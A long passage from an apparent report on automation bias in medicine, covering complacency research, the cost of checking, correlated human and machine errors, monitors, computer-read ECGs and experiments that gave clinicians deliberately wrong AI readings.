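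People can miss a machine's errors even when they are looking in the right direction. In 1997 Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges to the centre of the screen, and participants still missed many of the software's failures. A hospital that requires reviewers to open every image therefore ensures that the image is displayed, but not that the reviewer will notice an error in the software's reading.

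According to the 2010 review, people become complacent mainly when they are doing several things at once, and practice alone does not eliminate the problem. Telling people to verify the machine's advice does not reliably prevent automation bias either, and working in pairs may not help. In some experiments, letting trainees experience the machine's failures reduced complacency. Both novices and experts, including experienced pilots, were susceptible.

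In *Automation complacency*, Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025) apply this account to health care and argue that experts are no better protected than amateurs, because complacency is partly a learned habit. That seems right about whether experts look carefully, but less so about whether they spot the problem when they do. A dermatologist with 20 years' experience is more likely than a beginner to recognise a pale melanoma after examining it properly, but that experience can't help if the dermatologist looks at the picture for only half a second.

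### How a good record weakens the check

Suppose a dermatologist reviews 40 lesions a day that a program has labelled benign, and 1 label in 200 is wrong. There is a 61% chance that the first 100 labels are all correct. After several days of examining each picture and agreeing with the program, the dermatologist feels that careful examination adds nothing and spends a little less time on each picture.

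When a label is wrong and the dermatologist misses the error, the patient goes home and the melanoma is found a year later, perhaps at another hospital. To the dermatologist, the mistake looked no different from a correct reading. The same was true in the gauge experiment, where a fault that the participant missed disappeared after ten seconds.

The dermatologist therefore learns only about the errors they catch. If they catch 80% of them, the program appears to be wrong once in 250 readings. If they check less carefully and catch 40%, it appears to be wrong once in 500. The program now seems twice as reliable even though it has not improved, which gives the dermatologist a reason to check even less carefully. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, noticing a failure can break this loop by lowering trust. But at 40 readings a day, the dermatologist would now notice one about every two and a half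 working weeks.

People can come to rely on automation quickly outside the laboratory too. Sujan, Furniss and colleagues (2019), in *Human factors challenges for the safe use of artificial intelligence*, describe a study of 49 experienced drivers who learned the limits of a partly autonomous car and then made a 30-minute commute in it for a week. By the end, most had stopped watching the road and spent about 80% of the time on their phones or reading. Clinicians may keep checking for longer because they have professional duties and a patient's name in front of them, but the pressure of other patients waiting could lead them to check less.

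### Why "normal" is the hardest reading to question

Challen and colleagues note that automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine labels a case normal. One reason is that a normal reading gives the clinician nothing specific to examine. If a program marks a shadow on a chest X-ray, the radiologist can look at that spot and agree or disagree. To check a reading of "normal", the radiologist has to search the whole image for abnormalities, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

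A normal reading also fits what the clinician already expects. In the earlier example of a clinic where 2% of lesions are melanomas, only 1 benign reading in 785 is wrong, whereas more than nine flags in ten are false alarms. Clinicians therefore learn from daily experience to doubt flags and trust benign readings. A flag usually leads to a biopsy, which shows within weeks whether the program was right, but a benign reading usually ends the investigation, so there is no biopsy result to check it against.

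Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. Sujan and colleagues recount an example from 1985, when an engine failed on a China Airlines Boeing 747 near San Francisco. The autopilot compensated without alerting the crew, who discovered the failure only when they disengaged the autopilot and the aircraft rolled into a dive. A diagnostic program can similarly hide uncertainty if it labels lesions just below the threshold "benign", the same word it uses for those far below it.

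*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes how models given a narrower task can omit dangerous findings they would otherwise report. The paper argues that clinicians' limited attention compounds the problem, since someone who trusts the program is unlikely to search for what it left out. Earlier work on automation bias makes this a reasonable prediction, but the paper's own results are only about the models.

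### When checking less is a sensible use of time

Some researchers reject the idea that reduced checking is a fault. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that calling behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the real fault may lie in the design (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*). They also objected to how experimenters measured complacency. Even a person who divides their attention perfectly will miss some faults, because nobody can watch everything at once. To demonstrate complacency, an experimenter has to work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often.

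The gauge experiment illustrates the objection. Each fault lasted ten seconds, so a participant who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds and noticed every drifting needle would catch a third of the faults, about the same as the constant group. A glance every 12 seconds would catch 83%, about the same as the variable group. Whether 30 seconds was too long depends on how much extra glances would have interfered with the other tasks. Apparently they would have interfered little, because the variable group did just as well at tracking and fuel management. On that evidence, the constant group checked the gauges too rarely.

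*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* gives Moray more support. It calculated the best way to divide attention in a similar simulation and compared this with data from an earlier experiment. People with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than possible, but they became more efficient over time. If growing complacency had caused their poor monitoring, they should have become less efficient.

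In a clinic the cost of checking is easier to estimate. If a share e of readings is wrong, a check catches a share c of the errors, and each check takes time t, then

time spent per caught error = t / (e × c).

If 1 reading in 200 is wrong and a clinician catches 80% of the errors, the clinician has to check 250 readings, on average, to catch one error. At two minutes per check, that takes more than eight hours. If the program improves until only 1 reading in 2,000 is wrong, catching one error takes more than 83 hours.

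DERM's figures are close to those in this example. About 1 in 200 of the lesions it cleared in the surveillance data was a known cancer. If the company's dermatologists charged £17 for each second read, 250 reads would cost £4,250 per cancer caught. About 1 in 700 cleared lesions was a melanoma, so catching each one would cost nearly £15,000 and take about 29 hours. NICE has for many years accepted treatments that cost up to roughly £20,000 to £30,000 for each extra year of healthy life. By that standard, even without counting other cancers, reviewing every benign reading would be worthwhile if each melanoma caught meant an average of nine more months of healthy life. That gain is plausible for invasive melanomas, but less so for those still confined to the top layer of skin.

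The comparison also depends on what else the dermatologist could do with the day. In 500 minutes, they could see 33 patients from the urgent queue at 15 minutes each. At the 6% rate that NICE gives, about two of those patients would have cancer, which is more than the review would catch. But those two would have been seen eventually, whereas a patient with a wrong "benign" reading may have no other chance of an early diagnosis.

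Checking is therefore most worthwhile when a missed disease is dangerous but treatable and nobody else will look for it later. It is also worthwhile for groups of patients whose readings are wrong more often. If 1 reading in 20 is wrong for such a group, clinicians need only 25 checks, or 50 minutes, on average to catch an error.

A clinician needs a reasonable estimate of the error rate to make this calculation, but a reviewer who learns only of the errors they catch will underestimate that rate. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often people should confirm an AI agent's work, measures losses only in time. It also suggests that as errors become rarer, occasional checks serve less to catch mistakes than to keep the user's trust at the right level. The formula above omits that benefit, so it somewhat understates the value of checking.

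Moray's argument may mean that an individual clinician is not to blame for missing an error, but it does not make a hospital's safety plan sound. If the plan assumes that a reviewer catches 80% of errors, and the reviewer sensibly gives each picture only a few seconds because the queue is long, patients are less protected than the hospital thinks.

### Why two checks are not independent

Safety plans often wrongly assume that the program's mistakes and the clinician's are unrelated. Suppose a program misses 5 cancers in 100, and a clinician working alone misses 15 in 100. If their mistakes were unrelated, the clinician would miss 15% of the program's 5 misses, so both would miss 0.75 cancers in 100. But if the clinician misses 60% of those 5, both miss 3 in 100, four times as many.

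The important figure is the clinician's miss rate among the cancers the program misses. It can exceed the usual 15% even without over-trust, because these cancers tend to be faint or unusual, and many are hard for people to detect too. The earlier estimate by NICE's assessors implies that a professional who reviews DERM's readings overlooks 40% of its misses. The table uses that figure for shared difficulty. The split between shared difficulty and over-trust in the next row is hypothetical.

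| Per 100 cancers | Share of the program's misses that the clinician overlooks | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mistakes | 15% | 0.75 |
| Some cancers are hard for both | 40% | 2 |
| Hard cancers and some over-trust | 60% | 3 |
| Clinician accepts every "benign" reading | 100% | 5 |

The calculation assumes that the clinician reviews every lesion the program clears and acts on every cancer it flags. If the clinician dismisses some correct flags, as the family doctors in DermaSensor's study apparently did, more cancers are missed. The calculation also leaves out false alarms and treats the rates as fixed, although a tired clinician will overlook more than a rested one.

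Sorkin and Woods analysed correlated errors mathematically in 1985, using the case of a person and an automatic monitor that see partly overlapping evidence. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2002) applied similar reasoning to readers who look for cancer on X-ray films with a computer's help. They concentrated on whether the reader and the computer fail on the same films, because two moderately accurate checkers with different weaknesses can be safer than two excellent ones that share a weakness.

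In the example, a clinician who accepts every reading misses 5 cancers in 100, compared with 15 when working alone, so the program helps even a clinician who over-trusts it. Deferring to the program can also be reasonable when the two disagree about a single case. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree about 18.5 cancers in 100, and the program would be right about 14.25 of them. But the habit of deferring becomes dangerous when the program performs worse than it has in the past.

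### When the program gets worse and nobody notices

Challen and colleagues describe complacency as most likely when a system has generally been reliable, users have several tasks at once and their working shift is nearly over. They warn that complacency can become more dangerous under distribution shift, when new cases differ from the data the program was trained on. The clinician's trust comes from familiar cases, on which the program performed well.

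In the example, suppose that the program misses 30 cancers in 100 in a new group of patients, up from 5, and the clinician still overlooks 60% of the cancers it misses. Together they miss 18, more than the 15 that the clinician would miss alone. Assuming that the clinician's unaided miss rate stays at 15%, patients are better off with the program, despite the over-trust, only if it misses fewer than 25 cancers in 100.

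People are slow to notice when a machine becomes less reliable without warning. Tan and colleagues studied this in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, an experiment with a decision aid. Participants whose aid was right 90% of the time at first needed a larger drop in reliability to judge that it was failing than participants whose aid was less reliable from the start. Longer monitoring made smaller drops noticeable, but the difference between the groups remained after 100 trials.

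Participants in such an experiment can at least see and recognise errors. In a clinic, the visible evidence may be misleading, as in the earlier example of the new scanner with paler images. Clinicians who judged the program by its flags would trust its "normal" readings more even as those readings became less safe.

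## What happened with automated monitors and heart tracings

Hospitals have used instruments that produce their own readings for decades, and writers on AI often cite them as a warning. They argue that once a machine displayed the blood pressure or named the heart rhythm, clinicians stopped confirming it by hand. Some of the evidence for this was measured, but some is only recollection. For example, *Can we trust our ECG machines?*, a commentary for British doctors, suggests that many in primary care still rely on the computer's reading. A recollection like that is a good reason to investigate, but it can't establish how often doctors do this. The best measurements come from computer-read heart tracings, which are also the closest parallel to diagnostic AI. For bedside monitors, there is better evidence of how they go wrong than of whether staff stopped checking them.

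### Blood pressure cuffs and pulse counts

With a manual cuff, a nurse listens through a stethoscope for the sounds that start and stop as the cuff deflates. An automatic cuff senses small pressure waves from the pulsing artery. These waves are largest when the cuff's pressure is near the average arterial pressure. The device estimates the upper (systolic) and lower (diastolic) pressures from how the waves grow and fade, using a formula that differs between manufacturers.

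The formula works best when heartbeats are alike. In atrial fibrillation they vary in strength, which distorts the pattern. In 2012, George Stergiou and colleagues pooled 12 studies and found that automatic cuffs were about right on average for systolic pressure in these patients and 2 to 3 points too high for diastolic, though a single reading can be further off. A badly fitting cuff causes much larger errors. In a 2023 trial by Junichi Ishigami and colleagues, a regular cuff overestimated systolic pressure by nearly 20 points in people who needed an extra-large one, enough to make a healthy person appear to need treatment.

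The same machines display a pulse rate, based on the pulses that reach the arm. In atrial fibrillation some beats are too weak to get there, so the heart may beat 110 times a minute while the display shows 85. The pulse rate also doesn't show that the rhythm is irregular, which a nurse would feel at the wrist. NICE therefore tells clinicians to feel the pulse before using an automatic cuff and to measure blood pressure by hand if the pulse is irregular.

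That instruction does not show what staff do. An English trial of nearly 15,000 people aged 65 or over provides indirect evidence. General practices that prompted staff to feel patients' pulses, and to record a heart tracing if the pulse was irregular, found new atrial fibrillation in 1.64% of patients a year, compared with 1.04% in practices that provided usual care. Usual care evidently missed many irregular pulses, but the trial did not test whether automatic cuffs were the reason.

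Automatic cuffs also removed some human error. Many patients' blood pressure rises when a doctor or nurse takes it. In a 2019 analysis by Michael Roerecke and colleagues, routine office readings of people with raised pressure were 14.5 points higher than those from an automatic cuff that took several readings while the patient sat alone. Going back to the stethoscope for everyone would therefore lead to unnecessary treatment.

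### Fetal monitors that record the mother

During labour, a cardiotocograph (CTG) tracks the baby's heart rate with an ultrasound sensor on the mother's abdomen. The sensor detects movement and cannot distinguish the baby's heartbeat from the mother's. If the baby moves, or has died, the sensor may pick up the pulse in one of the mother's arteries, and the software may join the two rates into one smooth line.

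A midwife may not notice when a monitor switches from the baby's heartbeat to the mother's. The mother's heart rate is usually well below the normal fetal range of about 110 to 160 beats a minute, but labour can push it above 110. The monitor also sometimes counts each beat twice, so a maternal rate of 70 appears as a healthy fetal rate of 140. The MHRA, Britain's device regulator, warned in its *Medical Device Alert* (2010) that hospitals were still reporting adverse outcomes when traces looked normal, eight years after an earlier notice about the same monitors. Ireland's health service, the HSE, later issued its own alert because confusion between the two heartbeats had contributed to harm there.

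Manufacturers responded by having the monitor also track the mother's pulse and sound an alarm when the two heart rates match. This helps, but the comparison can still mislead. MNSI's *Safety spotlight*, from England's maternity investigators, describes a labour in which the abdominal sensor had probably lost the baby's heartbeat and recorded the mother's instead. A finger probe measured her pulse separately but took up to 12 seconds longer to calculate it, and a delay like this can make two readings of the same heart look like readings of two different hearts.

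*Full list of 117 cases of CTG-associated fetal or neonatal deaths* collects reports made to the FDA about monitors from several makers. The list does not establish that the monitor caused each death. It also leaves out cases where a midwife felt the mother's pulse, noticed that it matched the monitor's reading and moved the sensor, because no death followed.

Researchers have compared fetal monitors directly with checks by hand, which they have not done for most of these instruments. A 2017 Cochrane review combined 13 trials with more than 37,000 women, in which staff either ran a CTG continuously or listened to the baby's heart at intervals. Continuous monitoring halved the rate of newborn seizures, which are rare. It did not clearly reduce deaths or cerebral palsy, and it raised the rate of caesarean births by about 63%. Listening at intervals is therefore a reasonable alternative for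 many women, though it requires an available midwife.

### Pulse oximeters and dark skin

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger. Blood that carries oxygen absorbs the two kinds of light differently from blood that doesn't, and the device uses measurements from healthy volunteers to convert the ratio of absorption into an estimate of oxygen saturation. If few of those volunteers had dark skin, the conversion may not account properly for skin pigment.

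In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings from hospital patients with arterial blood samples, the reference standard. At the University of Michigan, when the oximeter showed a reassuring 92% to 96%, the true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. In a larger group from many hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. In both groups, a reassuring reading was wrong by this measure about three times as often for Black patients as for White patients.

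The error affected care during the pandemic, when doctors used oxygen levels to decide who should get certain COVID-19 treatments. Ashraf Fawzy and colleagues estimated in 2022 that doctors were 29% less likely at any given time to recognise a Black patient's eligibility than a White patient's.

It would be unfair to call this complacency, because the eye can't reliably detect a saturation of 87%, least of all in dark skin, and checking the reading properly requires a painful needle in an artery. Those who could have acted on earlier evidence were more at fault. In 1990 Amal Jubran and Martin Tobin had already found errors of more than four points in 27% of readings from Black patients on ventilators, compared with 11% of readings from White patients. The FDA's 2013 guidance asked makers to test on at least ten people, of whom as few as two needed to have dark skin. The agency warned the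 public in February 2021, and its draft guidance from January 2025 proposes testing on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones.

Before they had oximeters, clinicians missed far more cases of low blood oxygen. In a Danish trial of about 20,800 surgical patients, published in 1993, staff with an oximeter diagnosed low oxygen 19 times as often as staff without one. Signs that the heart muscle was getting too little oxygen appeared in 12 patients with oximeters and 26 without, but the trial found no difference in deaths.

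### Glucose meters and the wrong sugar

A bedside glucose meter measures the current generated when an enzyme on the test strip reacts with glucose in a drop of blood. One such enzyme, GDH-PQQ, also reacts with maltose, so meters that use it count maltose as glucose. Some kidney patients use a dialysis fluid containing icodextrin, which the body breaks down into maltose, and certain antibody infusions also contain maltose.

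Suppose a patient's glucose is dangerously low at 40 milligrams per decilitre, and the meter shows 200. A nurse gives insulin, which lowers the glucose further. The patient grows drowsy, the nurse tests again, and the meter still shows a high value. Retesting with the same strips reproduces the error, but a laboratory test that uses a different enzyme would reveal it.

In August 2009 the FDA reported 13 deaths since 1997 in which maltose or a similar sugar had interfered with these glucose test strips. In reports that gave both values, the meter's reading was 3 to 15 times the laboratory's. The agency told hospitals not to use the strips for patients at risk. The reports don't show how many nurses had doubted a high reading and sent blood to the laboratory in time. Sending every sample there wouldn't make sense, because a person with diabetes may need a result within a minute, several times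 a day. The patient's chart is a better guide to which readings need confirmation because it records the dialysis fluid.

### How a computer reads a heart tracing

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Software in the machine measures the waves and prints a diagnosis above the tracing. Most of these programs have followed rules that experts wrote, so they are not diagnostic AI. Doctors must still decide whether to trust the reading, much as they would with AI, but it is easier to check because all the evidence is on the same sheet.

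*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) explains that the software probably detects atrial fibrillation by looking for irregular beats without P waves, the small bumps that normally precede each beat. Extra beats can make a healthy rhythm irregular, and P waves can be too faint for the program to find. In one example, a patient's moving left leg produced ripples that the program misclassified as atrial flutter, a related rhythm disorder. A doctor could have seen that the lead connecting the two arms, which does not involve the leg, had no ripples.

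### Doctors shown a wrong interpretation

In 2003 Theodore Tsai and colleagues asked 30 hospital residents, who are doctors in training, to read 23 heart tracings, some with the computer's interpretation and some without. Seeing a correct interpretation raised the share of correct answers from 53% to 68%, while seeing a wrong one lowered it from 57% to 48%.

In the experiment by Tsai's team, residents who saw a wrong computer interpretation of a heart tracing agreed with it 67.7% of the time. Residents who had not seen it gave the same wrong answer 34.6% of the time because the tracings were hard, so the printed reading accounted for about half of the agreement. Challen and colleagues cite this experiment to support the claim that clinicians stop searching for confirming evidence. However, Tsai's team measured the residents' answers, not where they looked, so the experiment shows that the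 computer influenced them but not how.

On balance, the computer helped. It raised accuracy by 15 points when it was right and lowered it by 9 when it was wrong, so it would raise average accuracy if it was right on more than 9 / (15 + 9), or 37.5%, of similar tracings. However, some of the mistakes it introduced could be dangerous.

In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, Novotny, Bond and colleagues ran a larger version with 30 junior doctors and 100 tracings. In one phase, each tracing carried a single diagnosis, and the researchers deliberately made half of the diagnoses wrong. Doctors training in cardiology agreed with 30.7% of the wrong ones, and doctors training in other fields with 42.3%, though with 15 people in each group the difference could be due to chance. Even those who answered correctly felt less sure when the printed diagnosis contradicted them. Seeing wrong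 diagnoses half the time may have made the doctors more cautious, so they might accept a larger share of the errors from a machine that is usually right.

A wrong reading can also change the treatment without changing the doctor's interpretation. *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009) describes a trial in which 105 residents read one tracing after a short case history. Some copies carried a false computer finding of acute ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The residents interpreted the tracing about the same either way, but 30% of those with the false finding recommended a procedure to reopen or bypass the arteries, compared with 10% of the others. A study that recorded only diagnoses would not have detected this difference. Perhaps the false finding gave residents who already suspected ischaemia the confidence to act.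 Among those who diagnosed it, 54% recommended the procedure with the false finding and 25% without it. The trial used only one tracing, so the size of the effect could differ a lot for others.

### Patients treated for a rhythm they did not have

Three groups of researchers reviewed stored tracings to see what happened after a false reading of atrial fibrillation in ordinary care. The diagnosis matters because patients with it often take blood thinners for life to prevent strokes. *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bogun, Anh and colleagues, 2004) and *Erroneous computer electrocardiogram interpretation of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2012) covered hospital patients. Lindow's team reviewed tracings from 31 primary care centres in southern Sweden and included atrial flutter.

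| Study | Setting | Computer readings that were wrong | Wrong readings that the doctor accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogun and colleagues | Hospital | 442 of 2,298 (19%) | 24% |
| Bae and colleagues | Hospital | 98 of 938 (10%) | 15% |
| Lindow and colleagues | Primary care | 89 of 988 (9%) | 47% |

The oldest study covered 2,298 tracings from 1,085 patients, 382 of whom had at least one false reading. For 92 of those 382, the doctor who ordered the tracing did not correct the false reading. As a result, 39 patients received drugs they should not have had, such as blood thinners and rhythm drugs, and 90 had unnecessary tests. Intermittent atrial fibrillation became the final diagnosis for 43 patients.

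Later writers have exaggerated these findings. *Will You Tell Them When They Are Wrong?*, an article on automation bias, describes a 2004 study, evidently this one, in which doctors failed to correct more than two thirds of the false readings and a third of the cases led to wrong drug treatment. The study's own abstract gives these figures as 24% and 10%.

In Sweden, the patient records contained the doctor's own interpretation for 77 of the 89 false readings, and doctors had accepted 36 of those 77. Twelve patients started blood thinners unnecessarily. Lindow and colleagues found no major bleeds among them, but this is only slightly reassuring because, at the usual rate of 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds per 100 patients a year, we would expect only about half a bleed among 12 patients in a year.

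Over-trust explains only part of the 47%. The study had no comparison group of doctors who read the same tracings without a printout, and several of the errors were hard to spot. Family doctors also read fewer tracings than hospital doctors do. They asked a cardiologist in nine cases, and the cardiologist corrected the diagnosis each time. So the main problem may have been that many doctors could not tell whether the reading was wrong, or did not suspect that they needed help.

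All three studies provide more evidence on false alarms than on missed disease. Bogun's team and Lindow's examined only tracings that the computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation or flutter, so they could not count patients whose abnormal rhythm it had missed. Bae's team had cardiologists reread every tracing and found that the computer had missed 119 of the 959 with atrial fibrillation, or 12%. A Japanese task force, in its *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*, reports several patients who went untreated for years after the computer labelled their atrial fibrillation as a normal rhythm. The task force considers missed diagnoses less common than false ones but potentially serious.

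*Diagnostic accuracy of the PMcardio smartphone application* is more favourable about normal readings, arguing that data from several settings show doctors can safely rely on them. A program can miss atrial fibrillation and still be reliable when it reports a normal tracing, because most people with a normal reading are healthy and a program that misses atrial fibrillation may still report some other abnormality.

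### Whether doctors still defer

In *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025) judged that about 39% of the automatic readings for 526 patients were incorrect.

Doctors still overrule the computer's readings. Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, compared the computer's report with the doctor's final version for 159,630 tracings at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. Doctors changed 31.3% of the reports. They deleted 44.6% of the computer's findings of an old or new heart attack in the heart's front wall, and often added a finding of a prolonged QT interval, a warning sign the software had left out.

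The share of reports that doctors changed fell from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 18.4% in 2023. Chiu and colleagues suggest that better software may be the reason, but their yearly figures make it doubtful that this is the full explanation. In 2015–16, when 88% of the tracings went through version 22 of the program, doctors changed 47.6% of reports. In 2019–20 they changed 21.7%, though most tracings still went through version 22 or an older version and only 14% went through version 23. Even if doctors had changed none of the version 23 reports, they would have changed only about 25% of the rest, which is roughly half the 2015–16 rate with no newer software to account for the drop.

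The drop could be due to growing deference or to a change in which doctors read the tracings. Eight people read more than half of the tracings in the study, and the researchers could not allow for staff turnover. Any rewording also counted as an edit, so a doctor who stopped tidying up the prose would appear to have become more trusting. Nobody independently checked whether the doctors or the computer was right. To tell deference from better software, cardiologists would have to read the tracings from a random sample of each year's unedited reports without seeing the computer's version.

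Experience did not have a consistent effect either. Doctors less than 15 years out of medical school changed 24.7% of reports, those 16 to 23 years out changed 41.5%, and those more than 36 years out changed 28.4%.

### The Dilantin mix-up

A clinician can also notice a discrepancy and still trust the machine, as a nurse did in a Canadian incident from 2016 or earlier. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP Canada* (2016), a doctor prescribed Dilantin, a seizure drug, for a patient hospitalized with new seizures. A pharmacy worker fairly new to the area typed "DIL" into the computer, was interrupted, and then selected diltiazem, a heart and blood pressure drug, at the same 300-milligram dose.

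PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a case in which one nurse on the ward copied a drug order correctly onto the medication record, and another checked and countersigned it. The nurse who fetched the drug saw that the record did not match the display on the automated dispensing cabinet, and accepted the display. By the next morning the patient had very low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat.

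The cabinet only displayed what a distracted colleague had typed, and people had checked the handwritten entry more times than the one on the screen. The nurse apparently treated the display as an independent source because it came from a machine.

Patient Safety Solutions describes a similar case with insulin. A doctor misread "U-100", the strength of the product, as a dose of 100 units and entered it in the computer. The nurse thought the dose was high, but when she scanned the patient's wristband and the drug, everything matched the doctor's incorrect order. She gave the injection. Still uneasy, she looked through the old records and found that the patient's usual dose was 10 units. Prompt treatment with glucose prevented serious harm.

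### What incident reports can establish

A case report can prove that a failure is possible and often show how it happens. For example, a laboratory can add maltose to blood and reproduce the false reading behind the maltose deaths. When a hazard has a clear mechanism and a cheap remedy, 13 deaths are ample reason to act, whatever the rate. Repeated reports can also show that a warning has not eliminated a problem, as they did for fetal monitors between 2002 and 2010.

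Reports to the regulator cannot establish how often staff overlook false readings, because the share of overlooked errors that hospitals report is unknown. Suppose a monitor gives 1,000 dangerous false readings, staff catch 990, and hospitals report half of the other 10. The regulator receives five reports. If staff catch only 900 and hospitals report 1 in 20 of the other 100, the regulator again receives five, though staff overlooked ten times as many errors. Calculating a rate also requires knowing how many times people used the device, which the reports do not include.

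The files are especially misleading about how often clinicians catch the machine's errors. Hospitals mostly report errors that reached a patient, which by definition every check missed. Someone who reads a hundred of these reports will see only clinicians who trusted the machine, even if thousands of others did not.

Retellings of these studies can add errors. PSQH reports that in one study half of users noticed none of the technology failures introduced during "a typical work day". One of the two references it cites is the gauge experiment by Parasuraman's team, in which volunteers took part in a flight simulation.

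### What it would cost to check by hand

Computer readings save time and improve accuracy. In a 1995 experiment by Steven Hillson and colleagues, which Lindow's team summarise, primary care doctors read tracings 25% faster and diagnosed correctly more often with the computer's help. But two of the computer's rhythm readings were wrong, and only 24% of the doctors corrected one and 10% the other. The software can also be more accurate than doctors. When English family doctors read tracings from a screening trial, they wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 8% of people with a normal rhythm, compared with about 1% for the software, while doctors and software missed similar shares of real cases.

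Requiring staff to confirm every bedside monitor reading would use up time that patients need for other things. A ward with 30 patients and six rounds of measurements a day produces 180 blood pressure readings. If each manual repeat takes two minutes, repeating them all takes six hours of nursing time. Feeling each patient's pulse for 15 seconds at every round takes 45 minutes, and if 3 of the 30 patients have an irregular pulse, measuring their blood pressure by hand takes another 36 minutes.

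Checking selected heart tracings takes even less time. Lindow and colleagues propose that the Swedish clinics supervising blood thinners have an expert reread the tracing. The 31 centres produced 988 readings of atrial fibrillation or flutter in six months, or slightly more than one per centre per week. An expert who reread all of them would have corrected at least the 36 errors that the family doctors had accepted, or one for every 27 tracings. At two minutes per tracing, that is less than an hour for each error corrected and about two and three quarter hours for each patient spared an unnecessary blood thinner.

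## Experiments that gave clinicians wrong readings

The heart-tracing experiments gave doctors readings from software that mostly followed written rules. Researchers have since run similar experiments with diagnostic AI, or with readings that participants believed came from AI. Clinicians judge a series of cases, some of which come with a reading the researchers know is wrong. The researchers either write the false readings or choose cases that a real program gets wrong. They then compare the clinicians' accuracy on those cases with their accuracy when the reading is correct or absent.

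A wrong AI reading can appear much more harmful when compared with a correct reading than with no reading. Suppose doctors diagnose 60% of cases correctly on their own, 80% with a correct reading and 40% with a wrong one. A wrong reading lowers accuracy by 40 points compared with a correct one, but by 20 points compared with none. The 20-point drop is the harm from using the AI on those cases.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, whose categories range from normal to very probably cancer. The radiologists believed that an AI had suggested a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the program. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

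When the program's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every experience level chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% among the moderately experienced and 45.5% among the very experienced. Deferring to the program would have seemed sensible to the inexperienced group, who gave its accuracy a median score of 9 out of 10 and their own skill 2 out of 10, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*.

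The 60-point gap in the inexperienced group almost certainly overstates the harm. If these radiologists would have rated half of the mammograms correctly on their own, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by 30. Choosing the wrong category also doesn't always affect the patient's care. For example, the scale separates a normal mammogram from one with a harmless finding, but in both cases the woman simply returns for her next screening.

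### Wrong readings compared with none

*Human-computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), by Philipp Tschandl and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 302 participants diagnosed skin lesions from images, first alone and then with a program's probabilities for each possible diagnosis. With the program's help, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%, and the least experienced gained the most. The researchers also showed them probabilities that favoured a wrong diagnosis, and these misled clinicians at every level of experience, including experts.

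Two later skin experiments found very different amounts of harm from wrong readings. Micocci and colleagues (2021), in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, showed 50 family doctors skin lesions with readings from a fictitious AI. Wrong readings lowered the share of correct diagnoses by 24 percentage points and the share of correct treatment plans by 29, while the doctors' confidence went up. Küper and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 223 dermatologists make 24 classifications each. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 7 points, and correct advice raised it by about 3.

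In both experiments the doctors gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, so the order can't explain the difference. Dermatologists' greater knowledge of skin lesions probably explains some of it, although the cases and the advice also differed.

However, specialists can lose much more than 7 points. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), 10 readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms alone and judged them again six weeks later with Lunit, a commercial AI. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that Lunit missed. The readers found a median of 71% of these cancers alone, or about 10. With Lunit, they found 39%, or between 5 and 6.

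Eye-tracking cameras recorded where the readers looked. On the missed cancers, their eyes settled on a point 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 times without it. That drop of about 6% seems unlikely to explain why they missed nearly half of the cancers they had previously found. Perhaps they looked at the right spot but gave what they saw less weight, as participants did in the gauge experiments when the gauges were in the centre of the screen. However, these rates are averages over the whole mammogram, so they can't show whether readers skipped the area with the cancer.

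### Training in AI and evidence from patients

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI critically would catch its mistakes (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate a chatbot's answers. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

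Three graders scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. They assessed the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. Physicians given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% of the time with flawed ones.

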